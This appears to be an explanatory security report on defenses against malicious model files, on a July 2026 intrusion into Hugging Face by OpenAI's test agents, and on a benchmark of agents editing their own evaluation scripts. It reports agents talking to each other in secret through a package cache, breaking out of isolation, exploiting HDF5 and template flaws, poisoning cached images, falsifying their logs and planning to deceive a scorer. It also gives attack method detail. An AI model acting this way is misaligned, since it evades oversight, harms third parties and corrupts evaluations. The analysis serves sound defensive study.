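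Published results for ModelScan show a similar discrepancy. Kellas and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, while Ohayon and colleagues reported that it flagged every ordinary file in nearly the same collection. Ohayon's group counted any issue in ModelScan's output as an alarm, which may explain part of the gap. A team can therefore find out how a scanner will behave by running it on a few dozen of its own models, with the settings it plans to use.

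### PyTorch's weights-only mode

While loading a file, a restricted loader refuses any function that isn't on its list. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* confirms that the library's saving and loading functions use pickle by default. In weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, the loader permits only what it needs to rebuild plain tensors (arrays of numbers) and a few basic types. The example file above would fail at step 1, since print isn't on the list.

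In the tests by Kellas and colleagues, weights-only mode blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 157 of the 252 ordinary ones, or 62.3%. The 95 ordinary models it refused all came from four of the 16 libraries, namely flair (for text), PyAnnote (for audio) and two versions of YOLO.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one file that weights-only mode would not load. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

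When a file fails to load, the easiest fix is to turn the protection off. The flair library does this in its own loading function, so its users may not realize they are loading files without restrictions. *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki's notice about the new default, advises users to turn the protection off for files that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights. For some other files, users can add individual functions to the permitted list, but they have to decide themselves which ones are safe.

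PyTorch's weights-only mode has also had security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) describes one in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let a model file run code even with the mode on. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes that PyTorch's documentation had called the mode safe, so careful users had turned it on for this kind of file. Version 2.6.0, which made the mode the default, fixed the flaw.

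A second flaw became public on January 27, 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the loader didn't properly check some instructions and sizes, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation in an assessment three days after the disclosure, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

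The perfect result against the 84 malicious models doesn't show that weights-only mode protects against flaws like these, because all of those models relied on calling functions that the mode forbids. The mode greatly limits what a file can do, but a team still has to keep PyTorch up to date. It should also load files from strangers in an environment with no passwords and no write access to other artifacts.

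### Policies fitted to each library

Weights-only mode uses the same allowlist for every model, while PickleBall, the loader built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate one for each library. It reads the library's source code to find which types of object the library's models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them, and permits those. When a file refers to something outside the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the missing piece was just a record of its training.

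PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 ordinary ones (79.8%). Creating the list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading took about 2% longer than with unrestricted pickle.

PickleBall's gains were uneven. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, whereas weights-only mode loaded none. But it loaded only 15 of 51 models for the newer YOLO version, partly because the files referred to the same functions under inconsistent names. It also failed on two text-to-speech models that weights-only mode could load, because those models opened another pickle file later. The researchers had to edit some libraries' source code by hand before their analysis tool could read it.

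The lists also permitted far more imports than the models needed. The one for the newer YOLO version permitted 1,816, of which the test models used 63. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions harmfully, although they knew of no such attack. PickleBall also assumes that the library is trustworthy, so it would not have protected users against the compromised Ultralytics package, which was malicious before anyone loaded a model.

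### Scanners that learn or read context

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, doesn't use a list of functions. It counts how often each type of instruction occurs in a file and calculates its share of the total:

fᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

where cᵢ is the number of instructions of type i. A classifier then learns from labeled files which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious ones. In the five-instruction example, each type of instruction has a share of 20%. A file that called a harmful function with the same sequence of instructions would have the same shares, because the function's name isn't part of the calculation. SafePickle relies on malicious files having a different overall structure from ordinary ones.

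Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 ordinary and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and trained classifiers on some of them. On the rest, the best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the ordinary ones. Those rates would fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 ordinary files. If so, missing one more malicious file would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

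The same classifier did worse on data from another source, the PickleBall collection, in which the researchers counted 255 ordinary and 82 malicious files. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but also flagged 39.2% of the ordinary ones, about 100 files. Training it on PickleBall's own data instead reduced the false-alarm rate to 3.8%. The mixture of instructions evidently varies between collections of ordinary models, so a team would probably need to retrain SafePickle on the kinds of model it uses. SafePickle did detect all nine test files that the researchers had recreated from earlier work on evading scanners.

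DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, checks how a file uses each function. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records which function the file would call, with which arguments, and what later happens to the result. A language model reads the relevant part of this record and assesses whether it looks like normal model loading. For a YOLO model, the record shows getattr fetching a method of the detection component and nothing that touches files or the network, so the language model can pass the file.

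Leaving out routine steps cut the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. When Qin and colleagues gave the judge the full record instead, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

The group tested DITTO on 959 ordinary and 92 malicious models. Most of the malicious models came from the PickleBall collection, and nine were examples of ways to evade scanners. While preparing this set, the researchers found that one of the 84 models labeled malicious in PickleBall was harmless. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the ordinary ones over three runs. It took 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners.

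DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses as the judge. The results above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The 24 missed models were proofs of concept that did something like print a message through a system command. Missing them was an error only if a proof of concept counts as malicious. A team should probably block them anyway, because an ordinary model has no reason to run system commands.

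Even the default judge contradicted itself in 7 of its 20 false alarms over the three runs, describing a file's behavior as normal and then labeling the file malicious. An attacker can also write text that ends up in the record the judge reads. When Qin and colleagues added a false claim that the operations were routine, the judge still flagged the file, but they describe this test as preliminary.

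### Comparing the four defenses

The table shows the share of ordinary models that would still load if the team rejected everything a scanner flagged.

| Defense | Test set | Malicious models caught | False alarms | Ordinary models that still load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden functions (ModelScan) | Kellas and colleagues: 252 ordinary, 84 malicious | 89.3% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Forbidden and permitted functions (Picklescan) | Qin and colleagues: 959 ordinary, 92 malicious | 100% | 28.7% | 71.3% |
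| Weights-only mode | Kellas and colleagues: 252 ordinary, 84 malicious | 100% | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues: 252 ordinary, 84 malicious | 100% | 20.2% | 79.8% |
| SafePickle, on held-out files from its own collection | Ohayon and colleagues: part of 727 files | 87.5% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| SafePickle, on the PickleBall collection | Ohayon and colleagues: 255 ordinary, 82 malicious | 93.0% | 39.2% | 60.8% |
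| DITTO | Qin and colleagues: 959 ordinary, 92 malicious | 100% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Picklescan's figures, including its 100% detection rate, exclude the 1.7% of models it couldn't scan, some of which were malicious. ModelScan did worse on the larger set than on the smaller one. On the larger set, it could scan only 79.3% of the models and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones it scanned.

The test sets also contain a far higher proportion of malicious models than a team is likely to download. Suppose a team checks 10,000 pickle files, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates in the table, Picklescan would flag all 10 malicious files along with about 2,870 harmless ones, and few teams would examine them all. DITTO would flag the same 10 along with about 70 harmless files, which is a manageable number, although seven out of eight alarms would be false.

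If a scanner misses malicious code in a model file, the file runs with no further restrictions. A restricted loader blocks forbidden functions even in a new kind of attack, but it refuses more legitimate models than a scanner does. A reasonable approach is to load every file in weights-only mode and use a context-aware scanner only to decide whether to make an exception for a refused file.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

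A safetensors file can't contain the print example, because the format stores only numbers and metadata. Hugging Face reports that Trail of Bits has audited the format. For a team that can choose its format, safetensors is better than any of the four defenses, because the team doesn't have to maintain a list or judge whether a file is malicious.

A poisoned classifier keeps its backdoor when someone saves it as safetensors, because the backdoor is in the weights. None of the pickle scanners check for backdoors. The Microsoft scanner does, but only for certain kinds in language models.

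A model also needs code that arranges its weights into a network. For common designs, this code is in a library the team already has. The publisher of a new design may put Python files in the same repository as the weights, and running them gives the publisher as much access as a malicious pickle file would.

A configuration file can cause harm even if it contains no code. Suppose the classifier's configuration says that output 0 means "negative" and output 1 means "positive", and someone swaps the two names. The evaluation script compares numbers, so the score stays at 88.0%, but an application that displays the names would label most good reviews negative. A hash of the weights file wouldn't reveal the swap, but model signing can if the signature covers every file in the repository.

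Many repositories keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. A program that loads the pickle copy gets no benefit from the safer one, so a team should download only the safetensors file or configure its loader to reject other formats.

Attackers can also target services that convert pickle files to safetensors. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a weakness in Hugging Face's conversion tool that could have let an attacker replace users' models.

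Some other formats can run code. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript, a format for PyTorch programs, and HDF5, a general format for numerical data used by many models built with Keras, another neural-network library. The TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX model formats permit operations that an attacker could misuse in some settings, though the researchers knew of no real attacks through them.

Pickle scanners may not examine model files in other formats. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for Protect AI describes a separate service, Guardian, that checks uploads for both Keras and pickle exploits. Ohayon and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle, so the other formats are a smaller problem in practice. However, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with a dataset instead of a model, involved HDF5 files and dataset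 configuration files.

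## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face through a dataset

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models. When someone uploads a dataset, company servers called workers open it so that the dataset's web page can show the first rows, which means they routinely process files from strangers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing uploaded datasets that made these workers disclose passwords and then run the agents' commands.

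The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task specifies a known vulnerability in a target program, and the agent has to exploit it and retrieve a flag, a string that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the tests without its usual filters against hacking. It hadn't asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model and a small part from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

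Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages over a channel they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main events, with times in UTC, were these:

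| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in OpenAI's package cache |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI investigates an outage of the cache and replaces it with an empty one |
| July 8 | Agents in new ExploitGym runs start to exchange messages through the new cache |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet |
| July 11, about 04:40 | An HDF5 file makes a Hugging Face worker return its own local files |
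| July 11, about 16:00 | A template makes a worker run an agent's command |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

### An HDF5 file that refers to other files

An HDF5 file usually contains both a description of its tables and the numbers in them. A feature called external raw storage lets the file name another file that holds the numbers instead. A team could keep 50,000 tokenized reviews in one large file on a fast disk and describe them in a small HDF5 file. A program that opens the small file can then read the first ten reviews from the large one without specifying where they are stored.

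This becomes dangerous when a stranger's HDF5 file names a file on the reader's own machine. The HDF5 library opens that file with the reader's permissions and returns its bytes as if they were rows of the dataset. At Hugging Face, a worker read its own local files this way, and the preview service sent the contents back to the agent. They included the worker's source code and its environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), among them passwords and access tokens.

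The uploaded file was valid and, unlike a malicious pickle file, didn't run any code, so a scanner that looks for dangerous functions would have found nothing. OpenAI reports that an agent later used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker return a piece of its own memory that wasn't part of the dataset.

With external storage, the hash of the small HDF5 file doesn't cover the large one, so the team would also have to hash every file that the HDF5 file refers to.

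### A configuration field evaluated as code

A dataset on Hugging Face can come with a configuration that specifies where the data is and how the loader should read it. One kind of configuration that the workers accepted could contain templates, which are text with blanks for a program to fill in. A harmless template might join "reviews-" to the value of the variable "year" to produce "reviews-2026".

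The template engine, Jinja2, can also evaluate expressions, so a field containing 2 + 3 comes out as 5. Unless the program restricts them, expressions can call Python functions, including those that start other programs. In template injection, a service treats a stranger's text as a template and evaluates any expressions in it. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's workers evaluated these expressions without a sandbox.

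An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that a template could run one. Agents then used this flaw to take control of a worker, about 11 hours after the first successful file read. The source code that the HDF5 file had exposed may have helped them find the flaw.

Hacktron, which studied Hugging Face's public patches, infers that the service checked too late whether the path belonged to the dataset's own repository. By then, it had already set up whatever kind of storage the configuration specified and evaluated the template. Hugging Face fixed this by permitting only the five kinds of storage that the preview needs.

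The loading library had a list of permitted web addresses and rejected any address outside Hugging Face. Forkast explains that this didn't help because neither attack involved fetching a web address. The list was meant to stop a dataset from making a worker fetch internal web pages, but the HDF5 file made the worker read a local disk, and the template was text that the worker already had.

### How the account of the entry changed

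Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the entry differently. It named two ways of running code, a template injection and a "remote-code dataset loader", which runs a script that the publisher supplies with the dataset. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which lists the HDF5 file read instead of the remote-code loader and leaves the template injection as the only method that ran code.

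Elastic, a security and search company, treats the later version as a clarification. But a team running a similar service might have responded to the first notice by turning off publishers' loading scripts, and still have let strangers' HDF5 files read its disks.

In its first notice, published only three days after it had shut the agents out, Hugging Face said it was still assessing the effects on partners and customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers that the right level of certainty for a first notice.

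### The HDF Group's advice

The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, published its view within days of the timeline. In *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, its executive director, Heber (2026), writes that external storage worked as documented, that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code, and that nobody had compromised the library. Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software, without changes to the HDF5 library.

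Heber doesn't think this settles the matter. The feature is useful when the same people control the file and the machine that reads it, but many services now open files from strangers. He advises them to give the reading program as little access to the file system as possible, and to reject external storage unless they need it. The same caution applies to links to objects in other HDF5 files, virtual datasets assembled from several files, and plugins that the library loads while reading. A program that inspects files should list such references without following them.

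The HDF Group also wants to add a mode for untrusted files, in which HDF5 would refuse outside references by default. Until then, each service has to set up its own restrictions. Limited file permissions are probably the more dependable of Heber's two main measures, because they still help if the team has overlooked a way for one file to refer to another. They wouldn't have protected any passwords the worker needed for its job, so a service also has to keep them out of the process that opens untrusted files.

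### A package cache that every agent could use

The agents ran in containers, isolated environments with their own files and programs. The containers had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents needed to install software. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. When a container requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from a public registry and kept a copy for the next request.

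Tens of thousands of agents ran at the same time, and Artifactory let each one see in the cache what others had requested and create directories there. On July 8 one agent, whose task seemed to have no solution, created a directory whose name was a request for help. Other agents found it when they listed the directories, and replied by creating more. By July 13 they had exchanged about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, splitting each file across hundreds or thousands of directory names.

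Agents had done something similar before. On May 12, an agent that couldn't find a protein database wrote a file to Artifactory asking other agents to upload the database. By late June, agents had obtained administrator rights to Artifactory. A monitoring alert on June 27 led OpenAI's responders to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

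The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI replaced the service with an empty one, removed the credential many agents had shared, and fixed the flaw that had given them administrator rights. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt the message board two days later using a completely different mechanism. OpenAI acknowledges that the people in charge of incident response hadn't understood how important the agents' communication was.

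Creating a directory required only the access that every agent had for installing packages. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws that let them make Artifactory fetch addresses they chose. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's next release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. The agents then took over a test server that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and attacked Hugging Face from it.

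The agents also poisoned the cache. In an ExploitGym task, the target program runs in a separate container, which starts from an image (a packaged set of files and programs). On July 9 an agent sent Artifactory a request for an image. Artifactory took the storage location from one part of the request and the download source from another, so it fetched an image the agents had made and saved it under the name of a trusted one.

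If OpenAI's system had then started or restarted a target from that name, the agent would have been attacking a program it controlled and could easily have retrieved the flag. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any container ran the false image. METR also saw agents try to get modified targets into use, but found no case of this succeeding. The agents had no way to make a target restart from the cache.

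This attack exploited the link between a cache entry's name and its contents. In the GitHub cases, the attackers waited for the real entry to expire or forced it out, whereas here the cache itself mismatched the name and contents while fetching. Storing a hash of the genuine image outside Artifactory and checking it whenever a container starts would expose the swap in either case.

On July 13 the agents got Artifactory to run their code as well. The service deserialized parts of a cached Ruby package before checking them, which gave the agents the key Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found leftover key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read and used it to forge new credentials. Cleaning up after an intrusion therefore includes emptying the caches and replacing every key that might be in them.

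*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the design was bad because OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but gave them all one shared component with network access. This is a strong criticism, since the message board needed no vulnerability. GitHub's caches had the same fault, as jobs that should have been separate could write to the same store.

Making the cache read-only for agents would have stopped them from creating the directory names. But METR found that agents also requested pages with invented names, and Artifactory stored those names where other agents could read them. To prevent this as well, a team would need to give each evaluation its own cache or hide each agent's requests from the others.

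The shared cache also affected training. The internal model had trained while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. OpenAI believes that training reinforced this behavior and made the agents more likely to use Artifactory as a message board. A fault in the workspace can thus influence a model much as poisoned traces do, without anyone planning it.

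### Tasks without a solution

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Some tasks can't be solved as intended because the named vulnerability doesn't give enough control over the program. For example, the agent that started the main message board had a task in which the program discarded the output that the vulnerability affected. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited with the named vulnerability.

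That estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure, because if at least 30% of the tasks are impossible, models shouldn't have solved 78%. Either the estimate is too high, or models got some flags without solving the tasks as intended. The second is quite possible, since OpenAI's version of the benchmark apparently didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

OpenAI had given some agents very large budgets, so they could keep working on an impossible task for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they were allowed to reason for longer.

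### Answer keys or the scorer

Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. This was the usual explanation in July, and OpenAI's August report also describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions. The explanation fits the evidence that the only customer content the agents accessed on Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

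METR reached a different conclusion from the agents' messages and written reasoning. It found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents already had a way to produce the flags. ExploitGym computes each flag with a keyed hash,

flag = HMAC(seed, task details)

where HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key, here called the seed, into a hash. Without the seed, nobody can practically compute the flag. But OpenAI's setup used the default seed, which was public. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent had suggested that this would work for every task, and another later confirmed it against a real flag.

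The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts. They expected it to reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the named vulnerability, so they didn't simply submit the flags. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. One agent that coordinated much of the work also hoped that Hugging Face's servers might host the ExploitGym targets. METR couldn't find out why it hoped this, and the agents that looked for a connection found none.

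As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag. This would have been much simpler than the cheating the agents spent days preparing. If every agent had done it, the reported metric would have been 100%, even though 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model.

METR's account of the motive is better supported than Hugging Face's, because METR could read what the agents wrote as they decided to join, while Hugging Face had to infer their aim from commands. An answer key would also have been little use to an agent that was already confident its task had no answer. But 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and a stolen solution would have worked for some of their tasks. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence from September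 25, adds that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation, which would fit either account.

It's also unclear whether the plan would have worked. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably stopped them, but doesn't know which. METR didn't look closely at the agents' final submissions.

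### Detection and reconstruction

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts. The intrusion was discovered when several alerts turned out to be related. Most of the attack took place on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some had gone unanswered.

To work out what the agents had done, the investigators recovered logs from the Modal server that the agents had used as a base and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. They first tried commercial models to help read the logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, to decode most of the encrypted material.

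The result was a list of 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on July 11. Most of the actions achieved nothing, according to Fortune (2026). The count starts two days before the first successful file read because it includes what the agents did on the Modal server.

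OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until a week after the attack ended. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and the next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials there. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two while responding to the intrusion.

Outsiders could check parts of this account because the agents had used public Hugging Face datasets to pass commands to the workers and collect the results. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security company, describes two such repositories. The company listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including the agents' tools and stolen files. The objects cover less than nine hours of the attack.

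METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. It estimates that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing short stretches, so METR had only a little over 90% of that activity. METR also found that agents had falsified records of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests.

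The greater weakness is that METR delegated most of the transcript reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and their summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR writes that it can't rule out that they deceived it deliberately. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

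### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to administering several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found that they had looked at very little of its customers' content, only the five datasets and technical data about searches of the dataset service.

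OpenAI describes the data in more detail. One agent downloaded a private 16 MB archive of CyberGym, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. Other agents read rows from private datasets, including ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. The archive and the rows may all come from the five datasets that Hugging Face counted.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. This is the most important finding for teams that download models and data, because agents with this much access might have been able to alter files that thousands of pipelines load automatically.

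Dubach warns against reading too much into such statements, because the agents may have had a way to change a package even if no unauthorized one went out. They changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request, which made the company's automated build system run a small program of theirs. The pull request was closed without reaching any release.

The agents also held 14 users' credentials, and OpenAI says those users' accounts could write to the site. One agent repurposed a public dataset repository to store private data, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the repository belonged to a user or the agents. A team that depends on a dataset can check it by comparing the current files with hashes it recorded before July 10, when the agents found the credentials.

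## An experiment with agents that can edit their own evaluation script

The agents that attacked Hugging Face couldn't see the code that scored them, so they searched for information about it. An ML-engineering agent, however, often has the evaluation script in its own workspace and can raise its score by editing a few lines. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) measures how often agents do this and which protections stop it.

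The benchmark covers two ways an agent can get a false score: tampering with the evaluator, and using test data or test labels during training (train/test leakage). Atinafu and Cohen found that locking the evaluation script stopped tampering and denying access to the test data stopped leakage, but neither measure stopped both. Agents left to do the task in their own way edited the script in about half of their episodes.

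### From a fresh workspace to a label

An episode is one attempt at one task. It starts with a fresh copy of the workspace, so nothing an earlier agent left behind can affect it. The agent submits patches, which are lists of changes to files, and the benchmark records every patch. While the agent's code runs, a logger records which files the code opens. At the end, the benchmark compares the reported metric with a reference metric from trusted code and uses all the evidence to label the episode.

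The three tasks seem to involve tabular data, small photographs and the sentiment of film reviews, judging by Atinafu and Cohen's citations of XGBoost (a standard method for tabular data), the CIFAR photographs, and a collection of film reviews labeled as positive or negative.

The experiment used two small language models. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has about 7 billion parameters, and the other, from the family that *TinyLlama* (2024) introduced, has 1.1 billion.

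Atinafu and Cohen compared three kinds of agent. A scripted agent carried out the same attack every time, to show the worst that could happen. An inactive agent made no changes, so anything the detectors reported about it would be a false alarm. Ordinary agents used the language models to write their own patches. There were 120 scripted episodes for each combination of protections and language model, and 240 ordinary ones.

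The detectors rely on the evaluation script's hash, the log of opened files, and the comparison between the two metrics. The sentiment classifier shows why they need all three. Suppose its true accuracy is 88.0%:

| What happened | Script's hash | Access log | Reported metric | Reference metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | Unchanged | No test reviews read in training | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Tampering: the script counts 70 wrong answers as right | Changed | No test reviews read in training | 95.0% | 88.0% |
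| Leakage: the classifier trains on the test reviews | Unchanged | Test reviews read in training | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Drift: one borderline answer changes between runs | Unchanged | No test reviews read in training | 88.1% | 88.0% |

The two metrics agree after leakage, so only the access log distinguishes this run from one without leakage that has a very good model. Metric drift is an unintentional difference between the two metrics. Without the hash and the log, it would look like minor tampering, so the benchmark labels a mismatch alone as inconclusive.

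### Four combinations of protections

Atinafu and Cohen call each combination of protections a regime. In the mutable regime, the agent can edit the evaluation script and read the test data during training. The other three regimes remove one or both of these permissions. The table shows the results of the scripted attacks.

| Regime | Can the agent change the score by editing the script? | Can training read the test data? | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage |
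|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Yes | Yes | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Evaluator locked | No | Yes | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Test data denied | Yes | No | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both protections | No | No | Blocked | Blocked |

Evaluator locking means checking the script's hash and computing the trusted score with a clean copy of the code. An agent can still write a false total into its own copy, but this doesn't change the trusted score. The lock doesn't affect training, so a classifier that has memorized the 1,000 test reviews will still score 99.0% when evaluated with the clean copy.

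If the agent can't access the test data, the classifier can't memorize it. The classifier then has to learn from the training reviews alone and might reach its genuine accuracy of 88.0%. But if the agent can edit the evaluation script that runs at the end, it can make the script print 95.0% regardless of the classifier's answers.

The two attacks change the result at different steps, so each needs its own protection. This suggests that an attack at a third step could get past both protections.

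### What 0 successes in 120 episodes supports

Under both protections, no scripted attack succeeded in 120 episodes with either model, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in 120 independent episodes would be (1 − p)¹²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 2.5%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. The usual two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider, with an upper bound of 3.0%. At that rate, an agent would succeed about 30 times in 1,000 attempts.

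The bound also applies only to the attacks in the script. Repeating a fixed attack 120 times shows that the protection works reliably against it, for instance across tasks and random seeds, but gives almost no information about other attacks. For example, a lock on the wrong file would stop every scripted edit to that file, but an agent that looked around the workspace could still find the file that mattered.

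So the experiment is best read as a test of the logic in the table. The logic holds, and both protections worked as Atinafu and Cohen designed them to. A fixed script can't show how well they would withstand an inventive attacker.

### Edits in half of the ordinary episodes

The ordinary agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their episodes. The attempts succeeded in the two regimes without an evaluator lock and failed in the two with one. The paper's abstract says the lock eliminated the attempts, but its discussion suggests that the lock eliminated the successes. The latter is more plausible, because a lock stops an edit from affecting the score but doesn't make the agent less likely to try.

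A rate of exactly one half is suspicious. The two ordinary agents would produce it if one edited the script in every episode and the other never did. With 120 episodes each, that would give 120 attempts in 240, with no chance variation from one regime to the next. If each episode had been an independent coin toss, exactly 120 attempts would occur only about 5% of the time.

But Atinafu and Cohen give the rate as 0.5 in the discussion and "about 50%" in the abstract, so it may be rounded. Any count from 108 to 131 attempts would give a rate that rounds to 0.5, and if each attempt were a coin toss, the count would fall in that range about nine times out of ten. Settling the question would therefore require a separate count for each agent, not just the pooled rates.

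How far the result generalizes depends on whether the 240 episodes were independent. If they were, the true editing rate for agents like these would probably lie between 44% and 56%. If each agent had a fixed habit, the experiment would amount to two observations, one agent that edits and one that doesn't, and a third agent could have moved the rate to 33% or 67%.

An attempt also doesn't imply an intention to cheat. The benchmark counts any edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose. An agent might be fixing a crash, adding a line that prints progress, or rewriting every file it has seen. A model with 1.1 billion parameters might also put a change in the wrong file. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evaluator manipulation in about 50% of episodes, which a reader could easily take to mean that half of the agents were trying to deceive someone.

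*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, treats the same kind of evidence more cautiously. It only flags edited test files and solutions that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one. A person then reviews each case, since an honest solution may have missed an unusual input. Atinafu and Cohen's measure can still help a team decide whether to lock its script, because an accidental edit can spoil a score too, but it doesn't measure dishonesty.

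Another reason not to apply the figure to current agents is that both models were small when they came out and are more than two years old. Stronger models could tamper less, because they can improve the classifier without tampering, or more, because they are better at working out what the script does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks where they could skip checks, infer answers from nearby information or alter evaluation functions. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 line. These rates are much lower than one half, but the tasks and the definition of an exploit also differ, so the gap doesn't show that stronger models tamper less.

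### No logged leakage

The ordinary agents made no logged attempt to use test data in training under any regime. With no attempts in 240 episodes, the upper end of the 95% interval for the attempt rate is about 1.5%.

That bound assumes the log would have recorded every attempt. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their logger runs inside the Python process and can miss files read by a subprocess, a separate program which that process starts. They suggest tracing file access in the operating system instead, since every program has to go through it to open a file. A team that kept the test reviews on a machine the training job can't reach wouldn't need a complete log.

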